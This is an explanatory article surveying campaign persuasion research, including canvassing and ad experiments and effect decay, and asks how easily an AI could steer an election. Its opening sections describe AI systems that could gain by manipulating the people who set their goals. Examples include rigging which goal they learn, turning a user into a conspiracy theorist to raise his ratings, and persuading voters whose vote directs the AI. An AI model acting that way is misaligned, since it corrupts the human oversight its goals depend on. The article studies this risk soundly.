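# Campaign Persuasion, Swing Voters and How Easily AI Could Steer an Election

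## What it means to steer an election

Campaign persuasion is the attempt to change how people vote through door-to-door visits, phone calls, mail, advertising and, recently, conversations with chatbots. Political scientists have argued since the 1940s about how well it works. The question now also matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Some of them propose that AI systems should take their goals from votes or other collective decisions. An AI system that takes its goals from a vote may gain from changing the vote, and the size of that problem depends largely on how easily anyone can persuade voters.

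### Votes as a source of goals

The *value source* of an AI system is the person, group or procedure from which it takes its goals. The simplest is a *single principal*, one person whose instructions the system follows, such as a chief executive or a head of government. The usual reason for wanting a broader source is that everyone else has to live with that person's choices. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers the argument that an AI will behave better for the people it affects if those people decide how it should behave. That argument is supported partly by an old theorem, which states that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters judge independently, a majority becomes almost certain to choose correctly as the electorate grows. Sending the same message to millions of voters undermines the independence that the theorem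 requires.

AI developers have already experimented with collective ways of choosing a model's values. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), which favors collective decisions where one rule has to cover everybody, cites two examples. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public produced principles for a model to follow, and OpenAI's Democratic Inputs program funded 10 teams across 12 countries to explore ways for large numbers of people to take part. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes extending collective input to a system's infrastructure, objectives and design choices, which would add more decisions that somebody could try to sway.

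The most literal case is a DeepMind study, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), in which groups of four people played an investment game. In each round the players put coins into a common fund, the fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among them. The researchers trained an AI system to design the rule that would win the most votes, first among simulated players that imitated human ones and then, in repeated rounds of testing, among real people. Its rule won 66.2% of the vote against equal shares, 60.8% against payouts in proportion to contributions, and 54.5% against the strongest rival, which paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they had contributed.

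In that game, the system could win votes only by offering a rule that people liked better once they had played under it. A system with the same objective that could also talk to voters could win votes by persuading them. A later review, *Deep mechanism design*, acknowledges that training on votes alone yields a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership, and expresses hope that language models may help people deliberate. That would address the criticism, but it would also put the AI into the conversation in which voters make up their minds.

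### Why a system might gain from changing the vote

This can happen without malice. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the incentive with a child who is choosing between two careers and will adopt whichever one a parent names. The child gets a reward of 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. The child knows the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so it asks the mother. The child has followed the procedure faithfully but has still picked its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

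Armstrong and his co-authors call a learning process *riggable* when the learner's own actions change, on average, which goal it learns. They call it *uninfluenceable* when the goal depends only on facts outside the learner's control, so that asking just reveals it. For example, if a child's parents always agree, it makes no difference which one the child asks.

The average can mislead, though. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point for winning with that color. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns the point when the other side wins. Each color is still equally likely to be the one whose win earns the point, so the process passes the test for rigging, but the agent can now earn its point by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning. Similarly, a long record of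 election results with no lean toward either side would not prove that nobody had interfered.

A vote is uninfluenceable in this sense only if nothing the AI does can change how people vote. Nobody believes that is exactly true of elections, but it could be close to true, and research on campaigns is the best evidence of how close.

The incentive is stronger over longer periods. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes an AI system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. The system loses 100 points the first time, because Bob dislikes the content, and gains 100 each time after that, because by then he likes it. Over any period longer than two steps, a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them does best by converting him. Judging everything by Bob's starting preferences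 removes that incentive, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and each either rewards influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be practical. An AI that answers to voters every few years is in much the same position, because it has years between elections to influence them.

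Real systems may or may not find and use such an opening, but it is well documented that AI systems sometimes meet an objective literally in ways its designers never intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from machine-learning researchers, many of which describe this behavior.

### Steerability

*Steerability* is how much a deliberate effort to influence a decision-maker changes the probability of the intended decision. If a campaign raises a proposal's chance of passing from 50% to 60%, it has steered the electorate by 10 *percentage points*, the unit for differences between percentages.

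The word "deliberate" excludes undirected influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses recommender systems and generative models that filter which ideas reach people and so shift a society's goals in a direction nobody chose. This may matter a great deal over decades, but it isn't aimed at a particular decision, and experiments on campaign messages are a poor guide to it.

Steering a decision also differs from changing minds. The two are nearly the same when one person decides, but a campaign can change thousands of voters' minds without changing the result of an election. Judging whether a campaign could steer an election therefore requires estimating how many votes it would move and how many votes would be enough to change the result.

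### Measuring a persuasion effect

A *persuasion effect* is the change in support that a message causes, measured against a comparison group that did not get it. Opinions shift during a campaign even without the message, and the people who hear a candidate's message often already liked the candidate. Researchers therefore choose at random who gets the message, so that with enough people, the two groups differ on average only in the message.

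Random assignment also answers an objection critics raised to early studies that found little effect, which was that rival campaigns might be canceling each other out. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, point out that this cannot hide an effect in a randomized study, because the opponent does not know who is in which group and so cannot answer one group's messages and ignore the other's. A randomized study therefore measures what contact adds to everything else in the campaign, but not what would happen if the other side noticed and stepped up its own effort.

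Such studies come in two main forms. A *field experiment* randomly assigns voters in a real campaign to be contacted or not. Ballots are secret, so researchers usually measure the outcome with a survey. *The design of field experiments with survey outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) warns that the common designs for doing this are often expensive and vulnerable to bias. A *survey experiment* randomly assigns recruited participants to messages and asks for their views afterwards. It is cheaper and more precise than a field experiment, and it guarantees that people see the message, which a real campaign cannot do.

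In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) report a survey experiment with 5,198 people recruited online. Some watched a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, some discussed the question with a chatbot that argued the same, and a comparison group watched a video about an unrelated subject. Right afterwards, support for the policy was about 13 percentage points higher among people who had received either kind of persuasion than in the comparison group. About five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who came back, the gap was about 5 points. This fading between the message and the later measurement (or, in a campaign, the vote) is called *decay*, and here it removed more than half of the effect.

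Outside the laboratory, *exposure*, the number of people who receive a message and attend to it, is usually well below the number a campaign tries to reach. The average effect on everyone the campaign tries to reach therefore differs from the average effect on the people it does reach, and the two are easily confused in reports of campaign research. In an example from EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a methods guide for researchers who run experiments, 100 people are assigned to a program and 80 take part. The average outcome is 50 in the assigned group and 10 in the comparison group, so the effect on people *assigned* is 40. The 20 who never took part presumably gained nothing, so the whole difference must come from the other 80, and the effect on people *reached* is 40 divided by 0.8, or 50.

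Comparing the 80 participants directly with everyone who did not take part would be wrong, because people who decline a program tend to differ from people who accept it. A placebo allows a better comparison. In one study that EGAP describes, researchers made automated calls urging some people to vote and others to recycle, then compared only those in each group who answered.

The effect of canvassing can be stated per person reached or per person targeted, and either figure gives the right total when multiplied by the matching number of people. Suppose that canvassers try 100,000 doors, 30% open, and the conversation moves 2% of the people who answer. That is 2 points among the 30,000 people reached or 0.6 points among all 100,000, and both come to 600 votes. Multiplying the 2 points by all 100,000 gives 2,000 votes, more than three times too many. The effect on people reached is also weak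 evidence about people who didn't answer, who may be harder to persuade.

### From persuaded voters to a changed result

The total follows from three quantities:

**votes switched = people reached × effect on vote choice × share of the effect that lasts to election day**

The *margin* is the winner's lead over the runner-up. A voter who switches sides takes one vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so each switch changes the margin by two. Turning out a supporter who would have stayed at home changes it by only one.

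Chen and colleagues used a version of this calculation to estimate what a month of unskippable YouTube advertising could do. They started from the 5-point effect that remained after about five weeks, which already accounted for decay. Then they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an effect in a survey experiment would carry over to real advertising. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. They chose 1%, which left a lasting effect of 0.05 points, and multiplied it by an estimated 42 million viewers to get 21,000 votes. The median answer would have given 294,000. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from that discount, which is expert guesswork. The survey experiment also asked about policy, and some people who come to support a policy will not change their vote because of it.

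In a hypothetical electorate of 5 million where everyone votes for one of two candidates, a lead of one percentage point is 50,000 votes. If 25,000 of the leader's voters switch, the race is tied, and one more switch reverses the result. The table shows how many people a campaign would have to reach to reverse that result, and how many it would have to reach if the margin were 500 votes.

| Effect that lasts to election day | People to reach, margin of 50,000 | People to reach, margin of 500 |
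|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 500,000 | about 5,000 |
| 1 point | about 2.5 million | about 25,000 |
| 0.1 points | about 25 million | about 250,000 |

In an electorate of 5 million with a margin of 1 point, a campaign with a lasting effect of 1 point has to reach half the voters to change the result. With a lasting effect of 0.1 points, it would have to reach 25 million people, five times the electorate. Even if it reached every voter, it would need a lasting effect of just over half a point. If messages decayed as they did in the immigration experiment, that would take an initial effect of about 1.3 points. With a margin of 500 votes, a lasting effect of 0.1 points is enough if the campaign reaches one voter in twenty.

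Steerability is a matter of probability because a campaign does not know the margin in advance. Suppose that in the same electorate every result from a loss by 250,000 votes to a win by 250,000 is equally likely. Switching 25,000 votes shifts the margin by 50,000, which turns a tenth of those results from losses into wins and raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Switching 2,500 votes raises it by one point. If one side is sure to win by a million votes, switching 25,000 does not change the winner.

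Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on vote choice in American general elections is zero, which suggests that elections are hard to steer. But a lead of 537 votes in Florida settled the presidency in 2000, so a very small effect can be enough in a close election. Because no single kind of study covers both average effects and close margins, it makes sense to consider each kind of evidence in turn, starting with experiments in which real campaigns contacted voters.

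## Field experiments on campaign contact

The idea that campaigns change few votes is much older than the experiments that test it. During the 1940 presidential campaign, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same residents of Erie County, Ohio, and found that the campaign mostly strengthened their existing preferences. In 1960 Joseph Klapper argued more broadly that mass communication rarely changes opinions much. Political scientists use the term *minimal effects* for the claim that campaign messages change few people's votes in general elections.

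Many scholars later gave up the thesis that campaigns have minimal effects. Kalla and Broockman cite a review from 2000 that called the consequences of campaigns "far from minimal" and another from 2015 that declared the thesis dead, although a third, from 2006, reported that most researchers still accepted it. Most of the evidence for large effects came from studies that did not randomize contact, from primaries, or from surveys taken long before election day. To test the thesis, Kalla and Broockman gathered every experiment on real campaigns they could find and added nine of their own.

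### Forty existing studies and nine new ones

Kalla and Broockman started from a published list of studies, circulated it on academic mailing lists and wrote to most of the researchers to ask what was missing. They accepted randomized trials and also natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule determined who got a message. The 40 studies they found cover mail, phone calls, home visits, leaflets, television and online advertising in American elections. American universities may not legally intervene in candidate elections, so in every study a real campaign had chosen the voters and delivered the message. Kalla and Broockman used the average effect on everyone the campaign had selected and ignored subgroups that researchers had singled out after seeing the results. Where possible, they calculated the effect per person reached.

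Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect on vote choice of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −0.29 to 0.55. The best guess is that contact persuades about one voter in 800, or about one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. The requests to authors turned up at least five experiments with no effect that nobody had written up, so the published average may be slightly too high.

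That narrow range depends heavily on one study of campaign mail from 2004. Its estimate of 0.01 points is far more precise than any other, so it has about 70% of the weight in the average. Recomputing the average from the published intervals without it gives about 0.4 points, with a range from about −0.4 to 1.2. That is still small, but it is less precise and further from zero than the headline figure.

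The evidence on personal contact was much weaker. Eight earlier studies of calls and visits close to an election gave an average effect of −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, so the true effect could have been anywhere from about −5 to just over 1. Conversations also seemed the most likely kind of contact to work, since they raise turnout more than mail does. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies, seven of them randomized, with Working America, a canvassing organization affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation.

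In the randomized studies, Working America first invited voters by mail to take online surveys with dozens of questions, so that people would be less likely to connect the survey with the later visit. Canvassers then visited those who enrolled and gave each person either a persuasive message or a placebo, chosen at random. The two scripts were identical until the canvasser confirmed who was at the door, so the researchers could compare only people who had answered the door. In the persuasive version, the canvasser asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. Follow-up surveys measured the effect.

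The same organization's canvassing has changed both support and turnout, so a null result is less likely to mean only that the canvassers were bad at their job. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, its visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. In North Carolina in 2016, its canvassing increased turnout by nearly 2 points, an effect 43% larger than earlier research on home visits would predict.

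Personal contact had an average persuasive effect close to zero in the final two months of the 2016 general election. The four randomized studies from that period, in Ohio, North Carolina, Florida and Missouri, average −0.25 points, and the confidence interval excludes effects above about 1.7 points. Adding the older studies of personal contact and the two non-randomized studies raises the average to 0.58 points (confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). In a hypothetical electorate of 5 million with a one-point margin, switching the 25,000 votes needed to change the result would take about 4.3 million conversations at that average, or 1.5 million at the top of the interval.

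Kalla and Broockman used an election-day survey of 5,446 people to check whether one more contact made no difference because voters had already heard so much from campaigns. About 92% remembered television advertising and 54% remembered mail, but only 26% remembered anyone contacting them in person, so canvassers were not following many earlier visitors. Among the 718 people whom Working America had canvassed, only 38% recalled in-person contact from any campaign, compared with 24% of everyone else, so many people seem to have forgotten the conversation.

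### Early persuasion fades

When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the effect right away, the average effect was 2.13 points. Kalla and Broockman call this clearly positive, although the interval runs from −0.20 to 4.45. The interval excludes zero only when one study of several kinds of advertising, which found little effect, is left out. Leaving it out also raises the average to 3.16 points.

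The best-known case is a television experiment that Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues ran with Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign, reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (2011). In the opening months of the 2006 race, the campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio ads. The researchers randomized when the television ads started in each media market and how many ran, and they tracked opinion with short telephone interviews. Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in weeks when the ads aired and 0.17 points lower the week after, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials.

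At the maximum volume, television cost about $3 million a week. J-PAL calculates that shifting 5 points of a 14-million-person electorate means persuading 700,000 people, at less than $5 each. Kalla and Broockman obtained further data from Gerber's team to check whether, if the effect disappears within a week, a campaign could save its money for the last week. They found no clear effect from the same advertising closer to the election, and they found three other experiments with a similar pattern.

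| Contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Same contact, repeated near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Home visits, Ohio Senate, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Home visits, Washington legislative race, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Kalla and Broockman calculated these figures, which are in percentage points. Only the four in the first column are statistically significant. The individual later estimates are rough. Ohio's −0.2 has a standard error of 3 points, so that study alone cannot show that the effect disappeared. Pooling the later measurements from the older studies gives stronger evidence of decay, with an estimate of −0.59 points and an interval whose upper end is 1.35.

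In the online experiment on immigration by Chen and colleagues, more than a third of the effect lasted five weeks. But the experiment measured views on a policy, and participants were not hearing two parties argue about it during a campaign. An experiment far from an election is therefore a poor guide to how the same message would work in the weeks before one.

### Finding the voters who respond

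Kalla and Broockman found only three cases of statistically significant persuasion close to a general election with party labels on the ballot, and they warn that all three could be flukes. In each, the campaign had an unusual opponent and had worked hard to find out who would respond.

In the 2008 Senate race in Oregon, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson worked with a group that supported abortion rights. The group surveyed voters and sent mail only to those who said they shared its position. Many of these voters did not know that the Republican incumbent was not a consistent supporter of abortion rights. The mail corrected this and raised support for his opponent by 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6. Such a campaign is hard to copy because most voters do not answer surveys, and few senators hold a position on a prominent issue that is unpopular with their own supporters.

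In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers left flyers attacking the Republican governor over a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters appeared to move toward the Democrat and white voters away from him. Working America had not predicted this and removed many white voters from its canvassing lists. The third case was the presidential race in Ohio, where Working America again used its early experiments to redirect canvassers toward people who seemed persuadable.

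Kalla and Broockman report in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* that, in one state's presidential race, targeting based on experiments produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polling, experience and intuition. In a Senate race in another state, the difference was 9.3 votes. In a summary for Good Authority, a political science site, they estimate that the experiment-based targeting yielded many thousands of votes, which would have cost many millions of dollars to win by other means.

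The figure of 5.6 votes is measured against the organization's earlier targeting, so it may partly reflect the benefit of no longer annoying people. It also probably counts each switch as two votes. Kalla and Broockman do not name the state behind the 5.6 figure, but their published estimate for the presidential race in Ohio is 2.75 points, or about 5.5 votes per 100 conversations if each switch counts as two. The interval around the Ohio estimate runs from 0.3 to 5.2 points, or from less than 1 vote to about 10.

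The study behind that estimate was also not randomized. It was a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how opinions changed among canvassed voters with how they changed among other voters. This comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without canvassing. The same method gave estimates of −0.8 for the Ohio Senate race, −1.0 for president in North Carolina and 2.5 for the Senate there. The four estimates average about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1. Citing only the best of the four makes targeting look more reliable than it was.

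Working America has continued with this approach and now reports much larger totals. In *Chip in Now to Stand Up for Working People*, a letter to supporters, Morrison (2023) describes 225 randomized trials before the 2022 election to choose messages and targets, and another 207 on election day to measure the results. Morrison credits the program with 407,015 additional Democratic votes and says it added more votes than the winner's margin in the races for governor of Arizona and senator from Georgia and Nevada. Morrison also cites a study of Working America's members in three states, attributed to Kalla and Broockman, that found a gain of 6.9 votes per 100 contacts, give or take 1.4.

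The organization made these claims about its own work in a fundraising letter, and the totals include turnout as well as persuasion. The member result may still be right, but it applies to people who had already signed up. The 407,015 votes come to about 1.4 for every 100 of the 29.8 million people the program contacted. In an account of the 2020 campaign in The Forge, a publication for organizers, Working America says its members respond better than other voters with the same profile. It describes its 575,000 members in Pennsylvania, where it had been working for 17 years, as people who know and trust it.

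Longer conversations may also persuade voters more than the average campaign contact, which has almost no effect. People's Action (2020), a network of community organizations, tested "deep canvassing", in which the canvasser listens at length and exchanges personal stories with the voter. It reported a 3.1-point effect on Donald Trump's margin two months before the election, or about 1.6 points of vote share. People's Action pointed out that this was larger than the 2016 margin in nine battleground states, but canvassers would have to talk to every voter in those states to move the statewide margins by that much. It also called the method 102 times as effective as the average presidential program, but that average is so close to zero that almost any real effect would be many times larger. Kalla and Broockman's other findings suggest that some of the effect would have faded by November.

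### Contests without party labels

Campaign contact had larger effects in elections without party labels on the ballot. For ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a policy, the average effect was 3.23 points, with an interval from 1.44 to 5.03. Twelve of the 23 estimates come from a single mail program where most effects were around 2 points, so the finding does not depend on a few unusually large results.

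The average effect in primaries was 4.51 points, with a confidence interval from −1.40 to 10.42. The seven estimates behind it range from 0.4 points for automated calls to 42.3 for visits by the candidate. Kalla and Broockman describe the primary effects as significant, but their interval includes zero. Working America's 11-point effect in Philadelphia is better evidence. A second survey in the last week of the campaign found a 9-point effect but was too imprecise to rule out zero, so it is uncertain whether the effect lasted.

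In one North Carolina campaign, the same canvassers left flyers about the governor and flyers about a nonpartisan race for the state's Supreme Court. The experiment's estimated effect was about 9 points in the court race and about 4 in the governor's race, and only the first was statistically significant.

For *The Elements of Political Persuasion*, Dewan, Humphreys and Rubenson randomly assigned canvassers, messages and endorsements to different districts during a referendum campaign in British Columbia. They found a strong overall effect of contact from the campaign, but little sign that some canvassers were more persuasive than others or that the endorser's identity mattered.

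A public vote on how an AI system should behave would probably resemble a ballot measure more than a race between a Republican and a Democrat. With an effect of 3.23 points, and provided it lasted, a campaign in the hypothetical electorate of 5 million could switch 25,000 votes by reaching about 775,000 people, less than a sixth of the electorate. The effect would probably shrink if parties took sides, as they often do once a subject becomes prominent.

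### Party loyalty or information

Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. A campaign can persuade by telling voters something new or by making something they already know matter more in their choice. Late in a general election, voters have usually heard from the news media whatever they are willing to absorb, and both sides have already made their favorite subjects prominent. The party label also tells most voters which candidate they will agree with. Few American voters now hold views that would pull them toward the other party, so even a voter who learns something new about the candidates usually has no reason to switch.

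Two different kinds of voter fit that account. One is loyal to a party and discounts evidence against it. The other weighs new information fairly but already has so much that one more fact barely changes their opinion, which can look just as stubborn. If a voter's opinion of a candidate is the average of everything the voter has heard, someone who has heard four things moves a fifth of the way toward a new one, and someone who has heard 99 moves a hundredth of the way.

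Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested these explanations during the 2020 presidential election in four survey experiments with 113,742 participants and 291 messages. Voters knew far more about Donald Trump, after four years of his presidency, than about Joe Biden. Participants were more persuadable about the candidate they knew less about, which suggests that loyalty is not the whole explanation. Some partisans also moved away from their own party's candidate.

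That finding at least partly supports the information explanation. It also fits the rest of the evidence, since voters usually know little about primary candidates and did not know the Oregon senator's position on abortion. These were survey experiments, though, and the effects would be smaller in a real campaign. A persuader who accepts this explanation would look for relevant facts voters have not heard and would expect little from repeating familiar ones in a more appealing way.

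### Evidence from Britain

Nearly all of these experiments took place in the United States, where two parties dominate and voters are unusually polarized. Mark Pack argues in *Does political campaigning make a difference to election results* that the results may not carry over to Britain, where parties are less polarized and several compete for each seat, which goes to the candidate with the most votes. A canvasser there may change the vote of someone who likes a party but does not want to waste a vote on it, by saying that the party has a real chance locally. American voters choosing between a Democrat and a Republican rarely have that problem.

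Some British estimates are larger. In *Local campaigning*, Núñez studied three general elections and concluded that local campaigning raises a party's share of the vote by about three points. Parties tend to work hardest in constituencies they think they can win, so with estimates like this it is difficult to separate the effect of campaigning from the reasons a party chose the constituency. These estimates also cover a whole local campaign, whereas most American experiments measure the effect of a single contact.

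There is evidence for the mechanism Pack describes. Cowley's *The Professor Will See You Now* reports research on the 2015, 2017 and 2019 elections, which found that voters who had more contact with a party became more likely to think it could win their constituency. The difference between the lowest and highest levels of contact was 9 to 13 points for the Liberal Democrats and 4 to 11 for Labour. This may be enough to make a tactical voter switch, though thinking a party can win is not the same as voting for it.

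Other British evidence suggests that canvassers mainly get their own supporters to vote. Democratic Audit's *Party canvassers don't change people's opinions* (2017) uses a survey that interviewed the same voters several times between February 2014 and May 2015, and finds that canvassing increased turnout without changing voters' political opinions. *Parties are no civic charities* reports a randomized trial of Conservative visits and leaflets in a marginal constituency in 2014. Total turnout did not rise, but Conservative supporters became more likely to vote relative to supporters of other parties, particularly Labour, so the electorate became more Conservative even if nobody changed their mind.

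Randomized British studies of vote choice are rarer. Pack's *Does canvassing work* summarizes field experiments that Florian Foos ran with Labour in Southampton Itchen before the 2015 election. Canvassing raised support for the party, slightly more when the candidate did it herself, though Pack notes that nobody knew how quickly the gain would fade. Larger effects in Britain are plausible, but so far the evidence comes more from comparing places and voters than from experiments like those in America.

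### What a zero average leaves open

An average effect of zero can mean that contact did nothing, or that it moved some people one way and others the opposite way. An experiment with 56,000 Wisconsin voters during the 2008 presidential election suggests that contact can also reduce a candidate's support. Michael Bailey, Daniel Hopkins and Todd Rogers tested canvassing, phone calls and mail on behalf of Barack Obama. Support for him was about 1.9 points lower among people assigned to a home visit than in the comparison group, with a standard error of 1.1. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, so it is unclear whether the visits cost him votes, but they almost certainly did not win him any.

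The visits also made infrequent voters less likely to answer the follow-up survey. This can distort an experiment even when the assignment was random, because the respondents in the two groups are no longer alike. The researchers could check for this using turnout, since official records show who voted whether or not they answered the survey. If they had looked only at survey respondents, they would have wrongly concluded that canvassing increased turnout.

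If reactions differ as they seemed to in North Carolina, a campaign that knew who would respond well could gain from contact that is useless on average. Suppose that half of all voters move 3 points toward a candidate after a visit and the other half move 3 points away. Visiting everyone would achieve nothing, but visiting only the first half would gain 3 points among the people reached. To do this, the campaign would have to tell the two halves apart. Kalla and Broockman found no consistent sign that independents are the ones who respond well. In their experiments, the average effect among independents who leaned toward neither party was 4.3 points, but with an interval from −5.4 to 14.0, the estimate is too imprecise to show much either way.

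A formal test also found that the results of the late general-election studies varied no more than chance would produce. Large hidden differences between campaigns are therefore unlikely, but opposite effects on different voters within one campaign could still cancel out. The test does not show whether statistical models can find the responsive voters without expensive experiments.

The experiments also measure one contact at a time. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that effects too small for an experiment to detect might add up over a whole campaign, and suggest that a party could test this by randomly choosing which districts to contest hard or what strategy to use in each. In the experiments they reviewed, the candidates, their positions and most of the news coverage were the same for both groups, so the results cannot show what would happen if a candidate abandoned an unpopular position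 or the news changed.

Visits from the candidate may persuade voters better than the usual campaign tactics. In *What Persuades Voters*, Jared Barton, Marco Castillo and Ragan Petrie found that such visits in a 2010 local election had an estimated persuasive effect of about 21 points, with an interval from almost zero to 41. They concluded that the visit worked as a costly signal of the candidate's quality. If so, sending substitutes cannot produce the same effect, and cheap automated conversations might not either.

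Nickerson and Rogers ran the Oregon experiment, one of the few clear exceptions, but they remain skeptical of campaigns' influence. In *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* (2020), they argue that experiments tend to overstate what campaigns achieve, because the experiments test one element without the noise of a real contest or take place before voters' party loyalties are fully engaged.

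Kalla and Broockman are probably right that campaign contact has no sizable effect in most general elections, but a small effect could still change the result of a close race. If the margin is 500 votes, a campaign could reverse the result by reaching about 190,000 people at their best estimate of 0.13 points, or about 45,000 at 0.55 points, the top of their range for late contact.

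## Randomized tests of political advertising

Ads can reach almost all voters, far more than canvassers can visit. Most randomized evidence on ads comes from survey experiments, which usually find a small positive effect. In a few field trials, researchers have instead changed which ads people see in their ordinary social media feeds, and the effect is usually too small to distinguish from zero. The difference matters because ads could fairly easily reverse a one-point race if the survey estimates held across a whole electorate.

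### Presidential ads in 2016

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message*, ran the same survey experiment in 29 different weeks between March and election day 2016. Each time, the polling company YouGov supplied a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers chose ads that campaigns and outside groups had just released. They randomly assigned each person to watch one ad (in some weeks, two) or a placebo, which was a car insurance commercial. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote. In total, the researchers tested 49 ads on 34,000 people and made 59 comparisons with the placebo.

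On average, an ad moved the rating of its target by 0.049 points in the intended direction, a tiny but statistically significant effect. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points with a standard error of 0.7, so the true average could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 2 points.

Many theories of persuasion predict that ads have large effects under the right conditions, even if the average effect is small. To test this, Coppock and colleagues compared attack ads with positive ones, candidates' ads with those of outside groups, primaries with the general election, battleground states with other states, and Democrats, Republicans and independents with one another. Nearly all the differences were small and statistically unreliable, and independents were no easier to persuade than partisans. The exception was timing. In one version of the analysis, the effect on vote choice fell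 by about 0.9 points with each month of the campaign, which fits the decline that Kalla and Broockman found in field experiments. But the decline is uncertain, because seven ads that the researchers showed in more than one week worked about equally well each time.

The evidence that the effects are small is stronger than the evidence that they are all the same. The standard deviation of the vote-choice effects across experiments was 2 points, nearly three times the average, and the test of whether they were all the same gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for concluding that they differed. One of four such tests did meet the threshold, indicating that effects on favorability differed among groups of respondents divided by party and type of state. A campaign that had found the best of these ads might therefore have gained noticeably more than the average of 0.7 points,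 though probably no more than about 5.

The 59 results also show how selective publication can mislead. Only four of the effects on favorability were statistically significant, and three of those were the opposite of what the sponsors intended. If journals had published just those four, researchers would probably have developed theories about why campaign ads backfire.

### What campaigns gain by testing their ads

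A typical congressional campaign spends almost half its budget on television, and many campaigns now pay for survey experiments to find out which ads work. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed the complete archive of candidate ads that the technology company Swayable tested for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The archive covers 146 experiments, 617 video ads and about 500,000 respondents. Because it is complete, campaigns could not withhold unfavorable results.

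Participants watched either an ad or a public service announcement on a topic such as texting while driving, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100, so their estimates are close to percentage points of the vote but not identical to them. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects, with sampling noise removed.

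| Ads tested | Number of ads | Average effect on vote choice | 95% confidence interval | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, races below the presidency | 137 | 2.3 | 1.6 to 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 2020, races below the presidency | 189 | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential race | 292 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.3 |

The ads had the smallest effect in the 2020 presidential race, where voters already knew a lot about both candidates. The 2018 average is the least reliable because that year's surveys let people answer "no opinion" and the analysis excludes those who did. People who had not seen a candidate's ad gave that answer more often than people who had.

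Research assistants rated each ad for tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts and other features that scholars or consultants think matter. Hardly any feature consistently predicted an ad's success, and features that predicted success in 2018 often did not in 2020. "Pushier" ads were reliably associated with higher favorability in both sets of 2020 ads, but not with other outcomes.

A campaign therefore has to test its ads to find the good ones, and Hewitt and colleagues simulated how many votes this testing adds. They assumed that an ad costs $15,000 to make, that testing costs $2.50 per participant, and that advertising normally costs $200 per net vote, a figure from earlier research on television. A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it. With $5 million, it would win 25,000 without testing and 15,197 more with it. The best strategy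 in the simulation was to spend 10% to 13% of the budget on tests.

If a net vote is one vote on the margin, reversing a one-point lead in the hypothetical electorate of 5 million would cost about $10 million without testing, or about $6 million at the efficiency of the $5 million campaign.

These estimated gains may be too high. The simulation assumes that every ad's effect shrinks in the same proportion between the survey and election day, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The ads with the largest initial effects could also fade fastest. However, in other studies, policy ads that did better in a first test also tended to do better six months later. The simulation also sets the spread of ad effects at 51% of the average effect, but for vote choice in 2020 it was only about 40%.

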